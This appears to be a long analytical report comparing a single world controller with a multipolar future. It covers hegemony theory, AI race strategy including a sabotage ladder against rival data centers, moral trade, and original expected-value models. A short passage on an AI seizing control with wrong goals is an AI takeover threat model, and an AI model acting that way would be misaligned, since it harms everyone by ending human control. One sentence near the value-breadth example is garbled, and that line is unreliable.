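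Somebody leaked the draft to *The New York Times* in March 1992. Senator Joseph Biden attacked its "Pax Americana" thinking, and some analysts warned that its tone might encourage other powers to catch up, according to the National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008). Officials removed the sentence about a new rival and replaced words such as "preeminent responsibility" with "U.S. leadership", but kept most of the ideas. Historians disagree about how much the draft shaped later policy. The journalist James Mann saw in it a rationale for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

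### Does one dominant power bring peace?

Hegemonic stability theory, the idea that a dominant state can keep order, began in economics. Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so severe because Britain was no longer able to stabilize the world economy and the United States was unwilling to.

The reasoning concerns who pays for things that benefit everyone. Suppose keeping sea lanes open costs 30 a year and is worth 100 to the world. A state that gets 40 percent of the benefit will pay for it alone. If ten states each get a tenth, none of them will, because each would spend 30 to gain 10. But any four of them could split the cost at 7.5 each. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can keep states cooperating in this way after a dominant power declines.

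In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that the cost of staying dominant tends to grow faster than the leading state's ability to pay, until a rising rival challenges it, often in a great war.

After the Cold War, the debate turned to whether a world with only one great power is peaceful. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that it is, because no state can hope to win a contest with the United States for world leadership, so none will start one. Weaker states tend to side with the United States because opposing it would do them too much harm. The United States can also calm quarrels among other states, since everyone knows which side would win if it joined in. Wohlforth saw the main danger as the possibility that the United States might stop taking part in world affairs.

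In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro accepts that a world with one great power has no great-power wars, but he expects two other kinds of war. During the Cold War, a small state that fell out with one superpower could look to the other for protection. A small state that fears the only superpower has no such protector, so it may try to arm itself, and the superpower may attack to stop it. If the superpower withdraws instead, other strong states may fight each other.

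Monteiro supports this by counting years at war. The United States fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011. The first three rows of the table are his figures, and the last row is calculated from them, counting by calendar year.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two great powers, 1946–1989 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
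| Years at war, as a share of all great powers' years | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| New wars per great power per year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| New wars per ten calendar years | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The first and third rows divide by the number of great powers, which makes one dominant power look by far the worst. Before 1945 there were about six great powers at a time, so one that fought a war was averaged with several that stayed out. Counted by calendar year, great powers went to war less often when there was only one than when there were several, though more often than during the Cold War. Samples of four and three wars are also too small to show much about any system.

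Wohlforth (2012) replied that the period since 1990 was the most peaceful ever, measured by wars, deaths or the chance that any state is at war. He called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan", and noted that the long fights against insurgents there caused well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. He accepted the criticisms that his own theory covered only major powers and did not fully explain why those powers stayed at peace, which depended partly on the American choice to provide security abroad.

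Dominance was also fairly cheap for the United States. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth 2009) reports that the country spent about 4 percent of its output on defense in 2006, down from an average of nearly 10 percent between 1950 and 1970, but that this was still 46 percent of the world's military spending.

Even the evidence against having several great powers is mixed. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) finds that more wars occur when there are several great powers, but that these are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between the great powers. It also shows how hard it is to classify periods by their number of great powers, since three studies classified the world of 1919 in three different ways, one of them as having a single dominant power.

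None of this evidence comes from a single controller. Monteiro says his theory would stop applying if the dominant state could control how all the others behaved abroad, and when he wrote, eight other states had nuclear weapons that could deter it. The wars he describes arise because the strongest state can punish others but can't simply forbid them to arm. An established single controller would not have this problem, but a state that became one by growing stronger would probably have it along the way.

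### What a bid for dominance costs

The United States became dominant because its rival collapsed. States that tried to defeat their rivals did much worse. *The Past and Future of War* lists Spain under Philip II, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany in both world wars as powers whose leaders started wars hoping for hegemony. All of them failed, mostly against coalitions that formed to stop them.

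Rivals may also respond by building more weapons. When Germany began to build a large battle fleet in 1898, Britain built more and better ships and settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia. Germany spent heavily and ended up with less naval security and more enemies.

The most dangerous response is to strike first. Powell's model of preventive war can be used to estimate when a rival would do so. Suppose a bid for dominance would raise the leader's chance of winning a later war from 50 percent to 100 percent. A patient rival would do better to attack now, unless war would destroy at least a third of what the two are competing for. Nuclear war between large powers could easily destroy more than that, which makes open attack unattractive. But if the rival could stop the bid by sabotage that destroyed only 1 percent of what is at stake, then in the same model it would do better to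 use sabotage whenever the leader's chance of winning was about to rise by more than about one percentage point.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would sit still while another built an AI capable of overwhelming it. If the project succeeded, the rivals would be at its owner's mercy. If its owner lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. So rivals would try to stop the project, with steps that could become more severe:

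1. They would spy on it to learn how close it was to success.
2. They would sabotage it secretly, for example by having insiders damage the AI during training.
3. They would launch open cyberattacks on its data centers or their power supply.
4. They would bomb the data centers.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the major powers are already in this position, and that it can keep the peace if everyone understands it. To make it more stable, they suggest that states make clear how they would escalate and build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They argue against a secret government program to build superintelligence first, because rivals would notice it and respond.

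Critics doubt that states could rely on such threats. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while nobody has defined which step in AI research would justify sabotage. Rivals may also not notice that step, and they can't be sure an attack would delay the project for long. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), adds that spies who watch chips and power use could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has often worked without exact red lines.

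The nuclear comparison also breaks down because mutual assured destruction deters the use of weapons that both sides already have, while sabotage would stop a rival from acquiring a capability, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The attacker therefore has to act before it is sure of the danger. If sabotage reliably worked, few states would seek a monopoly and power would stay divided. If it never worked, the leader might win quickly. The worst case is sabotage that works only sometimes, because the leader is then hopeful enough to try in secret and its rivals are afraid enough to attack on thin evidence.

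### Dominance in the age of AI

Two widely read essays from 2024 argued that democracies should try to win the race for advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States and its allies to get there first, with a lead comfortable enough to let them slow down and make the technology safe. They would then offer China and other rivals a deal in which the rivals would share in the peaceful benefits and keep their own governments in return for not building superintelligence.

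Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain the lead by scaling up quickly, securing its supply chain and denying chips to its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a phrase that recalls the moment when the Pentagon drafted its plan to prevent a rival. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that no coalition could win such a race, because nobody knows how to control the systems it would produce.

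An executive order by President Trump in January 2025 made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", though for broader reasons than peace, namely human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It also proposed exporting American chips, models and software, on the theory that whoever had the largest AI industry would set the world's standards. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its fairly advanced H200 chips to approved customers in China. A government that wanted to be the only one with powerful AI probably wouldn't allow that, so "dominance" here seems to mean leading a market and keeping a military edge.

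China presents its own policy as cooperation. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, although in 2017 its government had set a goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. By late 2026 the United States and China were holding talks on AI, but neither had agreed to limit its pursuit of a lead.

The proposals differ most in how long the dominance would last.

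| Proposal | Who would dominate | How long | What others would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dante | One emperor | Permanently | Peace and a fair judge |
| Russell, 1945–1948 | The United States and its allies | Until a world government could take over | Survival, and a share in that government |
| Pentagon draft, 1992 | The United States | No end date | Security and open trade |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The United States and its allies | Through the development of superintelligence, with no clear end | Shared benefits and their own governments |
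| Amodei, 2024 | A coalition of democracies | Possibly permanently | Shared benefits for those who join |
| Trump administration, 2025 | The United States | No end date | Access to American technology |

Only Dante asks for a single controller in the full sense. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a group of democracies to be dominant, each with its own elections and courts, and such a group could hold many values. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still wanted democracies to have the advantage, but he counted democratic governments and AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power.

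A temporary lead can become permanent, however, because the leader decides when to give it up. Russell told an audience in November 1948 that the Western alliance should remain uniquely powerful "until the world has been educated into a unified sanity". He guessed that re-educating Russia would take about 30 years, but the alliance itself would judge whether the re-education had succeeded. Advanced AI makes this risk more serious. If AI systems can preserve their owners' aims for millions of years, a lead of a few months at the right time might determine who rules afterward.

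Rivals therefore have to decide whether to believe the leader's promise to share power later. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and get rid of its own bombs, but only once inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither would trust the other to keep its word, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb three years later.

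## What is lost when one set of values decides

If a leading power never gave up its lead, its values would determine what happened to everything within reach. People who argue for a single controller accept this in return for peace. The loss could be nothing or nearly all of attainable value, depending mainly on whether the right values, meaning those of the correct moral view, are linear or bounded. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures* that people who doubt there is a correct moral view can substitute whatever they would want after ideal reflection.

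### If chance picked the controller

As an illustration, suppose one in a thousand of the people who might hold power has the right values. The future is worth 1 if all resources serve those values and 0 if none do. If one of these people, chosen at random, controls everything, the future is worth 0.001 on average.

If the right values are linear, the average is still 0.001 when a thousand randomly chosen people share power equally and never trade. One friendly superintelligence and many tied in the same way in the ten percent case. In general, if a share p of the possible holders have the right values, the average is p however many hold power. So in this example, people with linear values lose nothing on average from having a single controller.

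The answer is very different if the right values are bounded. Suppose one flourishing galaxy is enough to satisfy them, and anyone who has them can secure that much, by trade if necessary. Then, if nobody carries out any threats, the future is worth close to 1 as long as at least one holder has the right values.

| People who share power | Average value if the right values are linear and nobody trades | Average value if the right values are bounded and cheap to satisfy, with trade |
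|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | Nearly 1 |

With ten thousand holders, the gap is almost a thousandfold. Ten holders do little better than one, so dividing the world among a few great powers might not add much breadth. Ten thousand officials from the same party would not add much either, because their values would be too alike.

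The gap also depends on assuming that a controller with the wrong values achieves nothing. If the right values take few resources to satisfy, a controller might satisfy them by accident. A dictator who wanted to fill the universe with monuments might let the people of one galaxy live well, because it would use almost none of his resources. If half of all possible controllers did this, a single controller would be worth about 0.5, and sharing power would only double the value of the future.

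### How people with different values gain from trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as trade that differences in moral views make possible. He gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poor, but he eats meat and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice that achieves something the other cares about a great deal.

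People with opposing goals can also trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. Both can prefer this deal even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each would then value the two political donations together as much as a single $500 donation to their own campaign, and would prefer the deal if a dollar for Oxfam did more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

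MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to galaxies in their Forethought essay on convergence and compromise. Suppose most people would be happy with a pleasant, fairly familiar society, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

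With trade, dividing control broadly can be very valuable even if the right values are linear, provided that most other people's values are bounded. Suppose the total utilitarians are right and make up 1 percent of the population. On a scale where the best future by their standards is worth 1, a controller chosen at random would have an expected value of about 0.01, and so would an equal division without trade. An equal division with trade could be worth close to 1.

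Two groups can also benefit from the same resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. If each took half the universe, each would get half of what it wanted. But if they filled the universe with beings who were both blissful and wise, and each group thought such beings 90 percent as good as its ideal, each would get 90 percent of what it wanted.

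Ord explains that moral trade requires two kinds of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is really avoiding meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Advanced AI might solve the first problem with unbreakable contracts, but a contract can't show what Paul would have done without it. Ord also warns that someone might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop, which is close to extortion. He expects people to stop offering such payments if they make things worse overall. He doubts that moral trade could ever bring gains as large as those from ordinary trade, which made civilization possible.

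A single controller could make a few of these gains alone. Ord gives the example of a man who wants to fly to Paris but worries about the climate, so he flies and pays to offset twice the carbon. A controller torn between several moral views could make similar compromises, perhaps using most galaxies as one view recommends and a few as another does. But he would do this only for views he already took seriously, whereas people who trade have to give their partners something in return even if they don't respect their partners' values.

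### Why linear values limit the gains

Trade works best when people want different things. Two people with linear values usually both want every galaxy, so any galaxy one gains, the other loses. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a compromise would achieve much more than each keeping their own share, unless some use of a galaxy suits them both.

People who seem to agree may gain least from bargaining with each other. In one example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, so Annie and Bob could each probably strike a better bargain with her than with each other.

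If the right values are linear, much therefore depends on how many other people have linear values. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear values. With N at 1,000, altruists would be 0.1 percent of everyone but 1 percent of those with linear values. If people without linear values traded away the distant galaxies, the altruists would end up with about 1 percent of them. That is ten times what they would get on average from a randomly chosen controller, but it is still only 1 percent, and the altruists might not agree on how to use it.

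The number of people with linear values may also grow. Once enormously rich people run out of ordinary uses for money, they start to spend it on whatever still satisfies them. That could be altruism, but it could also be shrines to themselves or owning more galaxies than a rival. Billionaires today give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 percent of what their wealth could earn, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate.

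One kind of gain is possible even with linear values. People may each have their own pet projects but also share some goals, such as ending suffering. Suppose each person controls one unit of resources and values a unit spent on their own project at 1, and a unit that anyone spends on the shared goal at 0.1. A person acting alone will choose the pet project. But if 100 people all agree to fund the shared goal, each gets 10 instead of 1. A single controller with the same values and all 100 units would still choose his pet project, which would be worth 100 to him, over the shared goal, which would be worth 10.

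Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses this reasoning to recommend distributing power widely, with taxes to enforce the agreement, but without making government too fragmented. In the example, the agreement is worthwhile only if there are more than ten holders. If people's values diverged completely, they would have no shared goal to fund. The shared goal improves the future only if it is closer to the right values than the pet projects are.

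### The 5 to 10 percent estimate

MacAskill estimates that a future in which humanity survives would achieve 5 to 10 percent of its potential. His earlier estimate was less than 1 percent. The arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise it to nearly 10 percent, and he lowered it slightly after further study. The estimate is a personal judgment, not derived from a formula.

The estimate averages over many kinds of future, including dictatorships and worlds full of trade, so it doesn't measure the value of a future under a single controller. MacAskill and Moorhouse base most of their hope on trade, which a single controller would rule out, so anyone who accepts their reasoning should probably rate a typical single controller below the average.

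The estimate also implies a limit on what safety alone can achieve. MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe that destroys nearly all of the future's value, and that a surviving future achieves 10 percent of its potential value. The future then achieves 8 percent of its potential on average. A controller who guaranteed survival and changed nothing else would raise that to 10 percent. Making surviving futures as good as possible, with the same risk of catastrophe, would raise it to 80 percent.

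### Would the controller be better or worse than average?

Some people expect a controller to become good, since a dictator with superintelligent advisers might work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this. If these readers are right, p is close to 1 and the loss of breadth hardly matters.

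MacAskill and Moorhouse think such convergence is unlikely. People today agree that health and wealth matter partly because these help with almost any goal, and the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. They compare moral views to people who start in the same place and walk in slightly different directions. After ten meters the walkers are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

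Better advice might not help a dictator. If there is a moral truth, it may be so strange or demanding that he would ignore it or prefer not to learn it. If there isn't one, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. A dictator could also choose advisers who share his assumptions, as politicians do now.

Moral progress has often come from mistreated people who protested, went on strike and persuaded others. A single controller could silence such people. But a commenter on *How to make the future better*, a forum post about MacAskill's proposals, worried more about a decentralized world, where competition might derail progress in philosophy. A secure ruler would have time for philosophy.

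The way people win power may also make a controller worse than someone picked at random. Suppose 10 percent of contenders have good values, but their scruples make each of them half as likely to win as each of the rest. The chance that the winner has good values is then about 5 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to expect people with the right moral views to win a contest of force. Such a contest would also tend to attract people who want everything, since someone content with one solar system has little reason to fight for the universe. The winner may therefore be unusually reluctant to leave any of it to others.

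However, the same pressures would affect a multipolar future, where ruthless people could also rise to the top of each state or company. And a single controller who came to power through AI might simply be whoever ran the leading company or government at the time. That person would probably be ambitious, but might not be much worse than the heads of the other companies and governments.

### Seeking power for oneself

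MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two possibilities to argue that almost nobody would be justified in trying to become the controller, even if few other people have the right values.

Suppose people with different values would never converge, however long they reflected. Someone with a billionth of the world's power might expect the future to be a hundred-millionth as good, by their own values, as it would be if they controlled everything. That fraction is larger than their share of power because they could trade with others. If they devoted their life to gaining power and ended up with a hundred times as much, it would rise to a millionth.

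Suppose instead that a fairly large share of humans, AIs and aliens would converge on the same values. If the chance of survival is 80 percent and a surviving future is worth 10 percent, someone could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a person could raise it by more than that with a lifetime of work. So unless someone is nearly certain that values won't converge, they should work on improving the future for everyone instead of seeking power.

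The argument doesn't apply to people who are already extremely powerful, as MacAskill concedes. If values never converge, a head of government with a 1 percent chance of controlling everything could expect a hundredth of what they want, ten thousand times as much as an ordinary power-seeker could gain. The argument is therefore weakest for the few people who could become a single controller. But this gives nobody else a reason to help them, because to anyone who doesn't share the leader's values, the leader is another controller who is unlikely to have the right ones.

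Powerful people may still prefer to share. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that the United States should want to share the benefits of superintelligence, because 80 percent of very large benefits is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of them. This is true for people with bounded values, but people with linear values would value the two equally.

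The best time to agree on sharing the future may be before anyone knows who will win, when every contender with bounded values gains from insuring against defeat. Once one contender is clearly ahead, it no longer needs that insurance. According to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, agreements that people reach before they know the winner tend to reflect what benefits all of them rather than who has the most bargaining power.

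## How large conflict losses must be to favor a single controller

A contender who expects to win control of the future might refuse to share it, arguing that sharing would lead to ruinous conflict. Whether that is a good reason depends on the amounts involved, which a simple model can compare. The model is original to this report, and its example inputs are illustrations, not estimates.

### The model

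Three inputs describe a multipolar future, and a fourth describes threats in general:

- m is the fraction of attainable value that the multipolar future would achieve without conflict.
- w is the share of resources that its members waste on arms, races and war.
- t is the share that they spend on executed threats.
- k is the harm that a unit of resources does in an executed threat, divided by the good it would do in its best use. (The earlier calculation about extortion used the letter w for this ratio.)

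The multipolar future is then worth m(1 − w − t) − kt. Suppose m is 0.10, k is 10, and rivals waste 20 percent of resources and spend 1 percent on executed threats. Waste lowers the value from 0.10 to 0.08. The threats then subtract slightly more than 0.10, leaving about −0.02, which is worse than nothing.

Three more inputs describe a single controller:

- s is the fraction of attainable value it would achieve if it lost nothing to conflict.
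- f is the share it loses to internal conflict, including the cost of preventing coups.
- c is the chance that the attempt to create it ends in a disaster that leaves nothing of value.

The single controller is then worth S = (1 − c)(1 − f)s.

All the inputs are averages over possible outcomes. A 30 percent chance of a war that destroys everything adds 30 percentage points to w, and a 1 percent chance that executed threats use 8 percent of all resources counts as a t of 0.08 percent. Averages are enough because each formula is linear in each input. This suits linear values, but bounded values need a different treatment.

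### Break-even points

If rivals waste a share w of all resources but never carry out threats, the two futures are equally good when m(1 − w) = S, or w = 1 − S/m. With m at 0.10 and S at 0.02, rivals would have to waste more than 80 percent for a single controller to be better.

That is far more than the 2.5 percent of output that the world spends on militaries, but less than the 90 percent that ten equal rivals use up in the simplest contest model. The break-even point depends heavily on the ratio of S to m. It would fall to 50 percent if S were 0.05 and rise to 99 percent if S were 0.001.

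Executed threats change the result much more. Setting m(1 − w − t) − kt equal to S and solving for t gives t = (m(1 − w) − S)/(m + k). The table uses the same values of m and S.

| Harm per unit (k) | Break-even t with no waste | With 20% waste | With 50% waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.03% |

The middle rows are close to what MacAskill seems to believe. In draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral views, he gives bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. If suffering and happiness take the same resources to produce, k is 4 to 10, and a single controller is better once rivals spend 0.8 to 2 percent of resources on executed threats.

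If m is 0.10 and k is 1, one percentage point of executed threats does as much damage as 11 points of waste. If k is 10, it does as much damage as 101 points of waste, more than rivals could lose by wasting everything.

Technology might therefore reduce waste and still make a multipolar future worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI with broad human-level abilities could prevent some conflicts caused by miscalculation. Such AI could also let countries make binding commitments, which would help them both cooperate and coerce each other. If k is 10, cutting waste from 50 to 20 percent would add 0.03 to the future's value, but an increase of only 0.3 percentage points in executed threats would cancel that gain.

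Successful extortion matters too, because it lowers m. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could make blackmail much easier, and that this would favor reckless groups, since a group that values many lives can't credibly threaten to destroy them. If extortion moved enough resources to reckless groups to cut m from 0.10 to 0.05, the break-even point for waste would fall from 80 to 60 percent, even if nobody carried out a threat.

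### When one controller would do as well as many

If m equals S, both break-even points are zero, so any conflict makes the single controller better. People with linear values come close to this case if they expect nobody to trade, as in the ten percent example.

Even in this case, m equals s, not S. The controller's own losses still count, so the controller is better only if waste exceeds 1 − (1 − c)(1 − f). The next table compares a controller who would achieve a quarter as much as a peaceful multipolar future with one who would achieve just as much. In both cases m is 0.10, and the break-even points for threats assume that k is 10 and that rivals waste nothing.

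| Chance of disaster (c) | Internal losses (f) | Break-even waste if s = 0.025 | Break-even threats if s = 0.025 | Break-even waste if s = 0.10 | Break-even threats if s = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 75% | 0.74% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 5% | 80% | 0.79% | 19% | 0.19% |
| 15% | 20% | 83% | 0.82% | 32% | 0.32% |
| 50% | 20% | 90% | 0.89% | 60% | 0.59% |

c and f barely matter if the controller's values are much worse than a mixture of many people's, but they matter a great deal if the controller would do about as well, because nothing else then favors sharing power.

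The 15 percent figure for c appears in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models whether countries would agree to stop a race to superintelligence. The paper assumes a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control. In support, it cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of such a disaster. The 15 percent figure isn't derived from these surveys, and the paper acknowledges that they involve a lot of uncertainty.

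The figure also isn't specific to a bid for sole control, since several rivals racing to build the same technology would run much of the same risk. If a multipolar future has a chance d of the same disaster, its value should be multiplied by 1 − d, and if d equals c the two factors cancel out. Only the extra risk that the bid creates counts against the controller. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives one reason to expect some extra risk. Today's rivals already hold weapons that could destroy civilization, and they could strike first when one power tries to rise above the rest.

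A bid can also fail harmlessly and leave the multipolar future as it was. Suppose a bid has a 20 percent chance of success, a 15 percent chance of disaster, and a 65 percent chance of changing nothing. If it changes nothing, the outcome is the same as if no one had made the bid, so that case drops out of the comparison. Disaster accounts for 15 of the remaining 35 percentage points, so c is 15/35, or 43 percent. With s at 0.10 and f at 5 percent, the break-even point for waste is then 46 percent instead of 19 percent. A bid that is unlikely to succeed is therefore much harder to justify than its chance of disaster alone suggests.

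*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that putting all power in one organization encourages a fierce internal struggle that favors ruthless people. That struggle would raise f if it destroyed resources and lower s if worse people won it.

### If the controller does harm

A single controller could also be worse than nothing. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), if one AI system gained control with the wrong goals, the best result would be a universe full of something worthless, such as paperclips, and the worst would be suffering on a vast scale. In the model, s would then be at most zero and could be far lower.

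If a single controller would be harmful, so that S is negative, waste alone cannot favor it, because a multipolar future in which rivals waste everything is still worth 0. Only executed threats can make the multipolar future worse than the controller's. With m at 0.10 and S at −0.05, the break-even point for threats is 13.6 percent if k is 1 and 0.15 percent if k is 100. Both figures are about twice as high as when S is 0.02.

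A small chance of cruelty is enough to make S negative. Suppose most possible controllers would achieve 0.025, but a few would produce a future worth −1, for example by spending 1 percent of resources on torture when k is 100. If more than about one in 41 controllers were this cruel, the average would fall below zero.

When k is very large, value breadth hardly affects the result. Suppose a multipolar future spends a share t on executed threats and a single controller spends a share h on cruelty. As k grows, the break-even t approaches h. If h is 1 percent, k is 100 and the controller's future contains nothing good, the break-even t is 1.1 percent. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, which is written for people who give priority to reducing suffering, contrasts uncontrolled settlement of space with a future in which "compassionate and wise actors" are in control. That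 comparison favors control, but it assumes that the controllers are good and that there is more than one.

If the controller is harmful, c and f improve the result, because a coup or a disaster would stop the harm. This holds only if the disaster itself is worth 0, and a struggle for control in which the contenders carried out threats could be worse than that.

### How many people should share power

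The model treats m, w and t as separate inputs, but all three may rise with the number of people who share power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks what number would be best, assuming that the right values are linear. It divides powerholders into four kinds:

- "Bodhisattvas" have the right values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings.
- Rivals want the same distant galaxies for something incompatible.
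- Easygoers care mainly about the Milky Way and nearby galaxies.
- Destroyers would ruin everything, for example by triggering vacuum decay.

The easygoers leave the distant galaxies to the bodhisattvas and rivals, who divide them in proportion to their numbers. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share, or zero if there is at least one destroyer. The table applies this model, assuming that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

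| People who share power | Value with no destroyers | If one person in a million is a destroyer | If one person in 10,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 | Practically 0 |

A single controller is the worst choice in most of the table, but it beats 100,000 holders if destroyers are as common as bodhisattvas. At that same rate, 10,000 holders would still be more than a thousand times better than one. One controller would beat 10,000 holders only if the chance that they included a destroyer exceeded 99.9 percent.

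Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, and on that guess the best number of holders is about 10,000. Its other calculations, which include gains from funding shared goals, extend the range to about a million. Forethought calls its destroyer rate "a wild guess" and thinks ruin by one person is unlikely, because the others could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. It also notes that its results assume holders differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen living people do, which probably would not be true of a small group that seized power together.

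Destroyers in this model can't push the future below zero, so the model leaves out what makes executed threats so dangerous. If one destroyer were enough to bring the future to −1 instead of 0, and one person in 10,000 were a destroyer, a future with 10,000 holders would be worth about −0.47 instead of 0.16. A future with a single controller would be worth about 0, because the controller would have only one chance in 10,000 of being a destroyer. But if one person in a million were a destroyer, a future with 10,000 holders would still be worth about 0.42.

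### How the result depends on the moral view

MacAskill and Moorhouse's classification of moral views, used earlier, also shows which inputs matter on each view. For the linear views, the table again assumes that m is 0.10 and S is 0.02. For views with a limit on how good things can get, it assumes that a peaceful multipolar future reaches the limit and that half of all possible controllers would too.

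| Moral view | What decides the comparison | What would favor a single controller |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, k = 1 | How far m exceeds S | Waste above 80%, or executed threats above 7.3% |
| Linear, k = 100 | How much harm each future contains | Executed threats above 0.08% |
| Limit on good, applied after subtracting bads | Whether goods outweigh bads in total | Bads outweighing goods in at least half of possible multipolar futures |
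| Separate, equal limits on goods and bads | Whether serious harm happens anywhere | A chance of such harm more than 50 points higher in a multipolar future |
| Limit on goods only, with bads added separately | How much harm each future contains | Even slightly more harm in a multipolar future |

The verdict on linear views with light bads is uncertain because m is uncertain. If few other people want the distant galaxies, trade could bring m close to 1, and rivals would have to waste about 98 percent of resources before a controller worth 0.02 was better. If most people want them, m is close to s, and whether a controller is better depends on the controller's own losses.

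If the limit applies after subtracting bads, waste hardly matters. A multipolar future that scored 0.10 on a linear scale and wasted 99 percent of its resources would still have as much good as 20 million galaxies put to their best use. Executed threats matter only once they cancel all the good, which happens when t reaches 0.10/(0.10 + k), assuming no waste. That is 9.1 percent if k is 1 and 0.1 percent if k is 100. As t passes that point, the future goes from nearly perfect to worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this change implausible. On such a view, a future with a million galaxies of horrors, exactly balanced by goods elsewhere, would become mostly great if somebody added one happy solar system.

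Separate limits on goods and bads make the result far more sensitive to harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if goods and bads count equally, a future spread over 10²² stars falls short of half of its attainable value once about one star's worth of resources goes to something terrible. In a universe of independent groups, somebody would probably do that much harm even if nobody made threats. A single controller with consistent rules might avoid it, so this view may favor a single controller more easily than linear values do. But an authority that banned only cruelty and left everything else to its members would avoid it equally well.

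Someone unsure which view is right has to combine them, and the result depends on the method. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with equal confidence in three views: a linear view, one that limits how good and how bad a future can be, and one that limits only how good it can be. If all three set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, the worst feasible future might be −1 on the first two and −10,000 on the third. Its average value is then about −3,300, so raising its chance by 0.03 percentage points would cancel the gain from replacing extinction with the best feasible future. Between a future with a single controller and one without, whichever had the smaller chance of ending in the worst way would almost certainly be better, whatever else it achieved.

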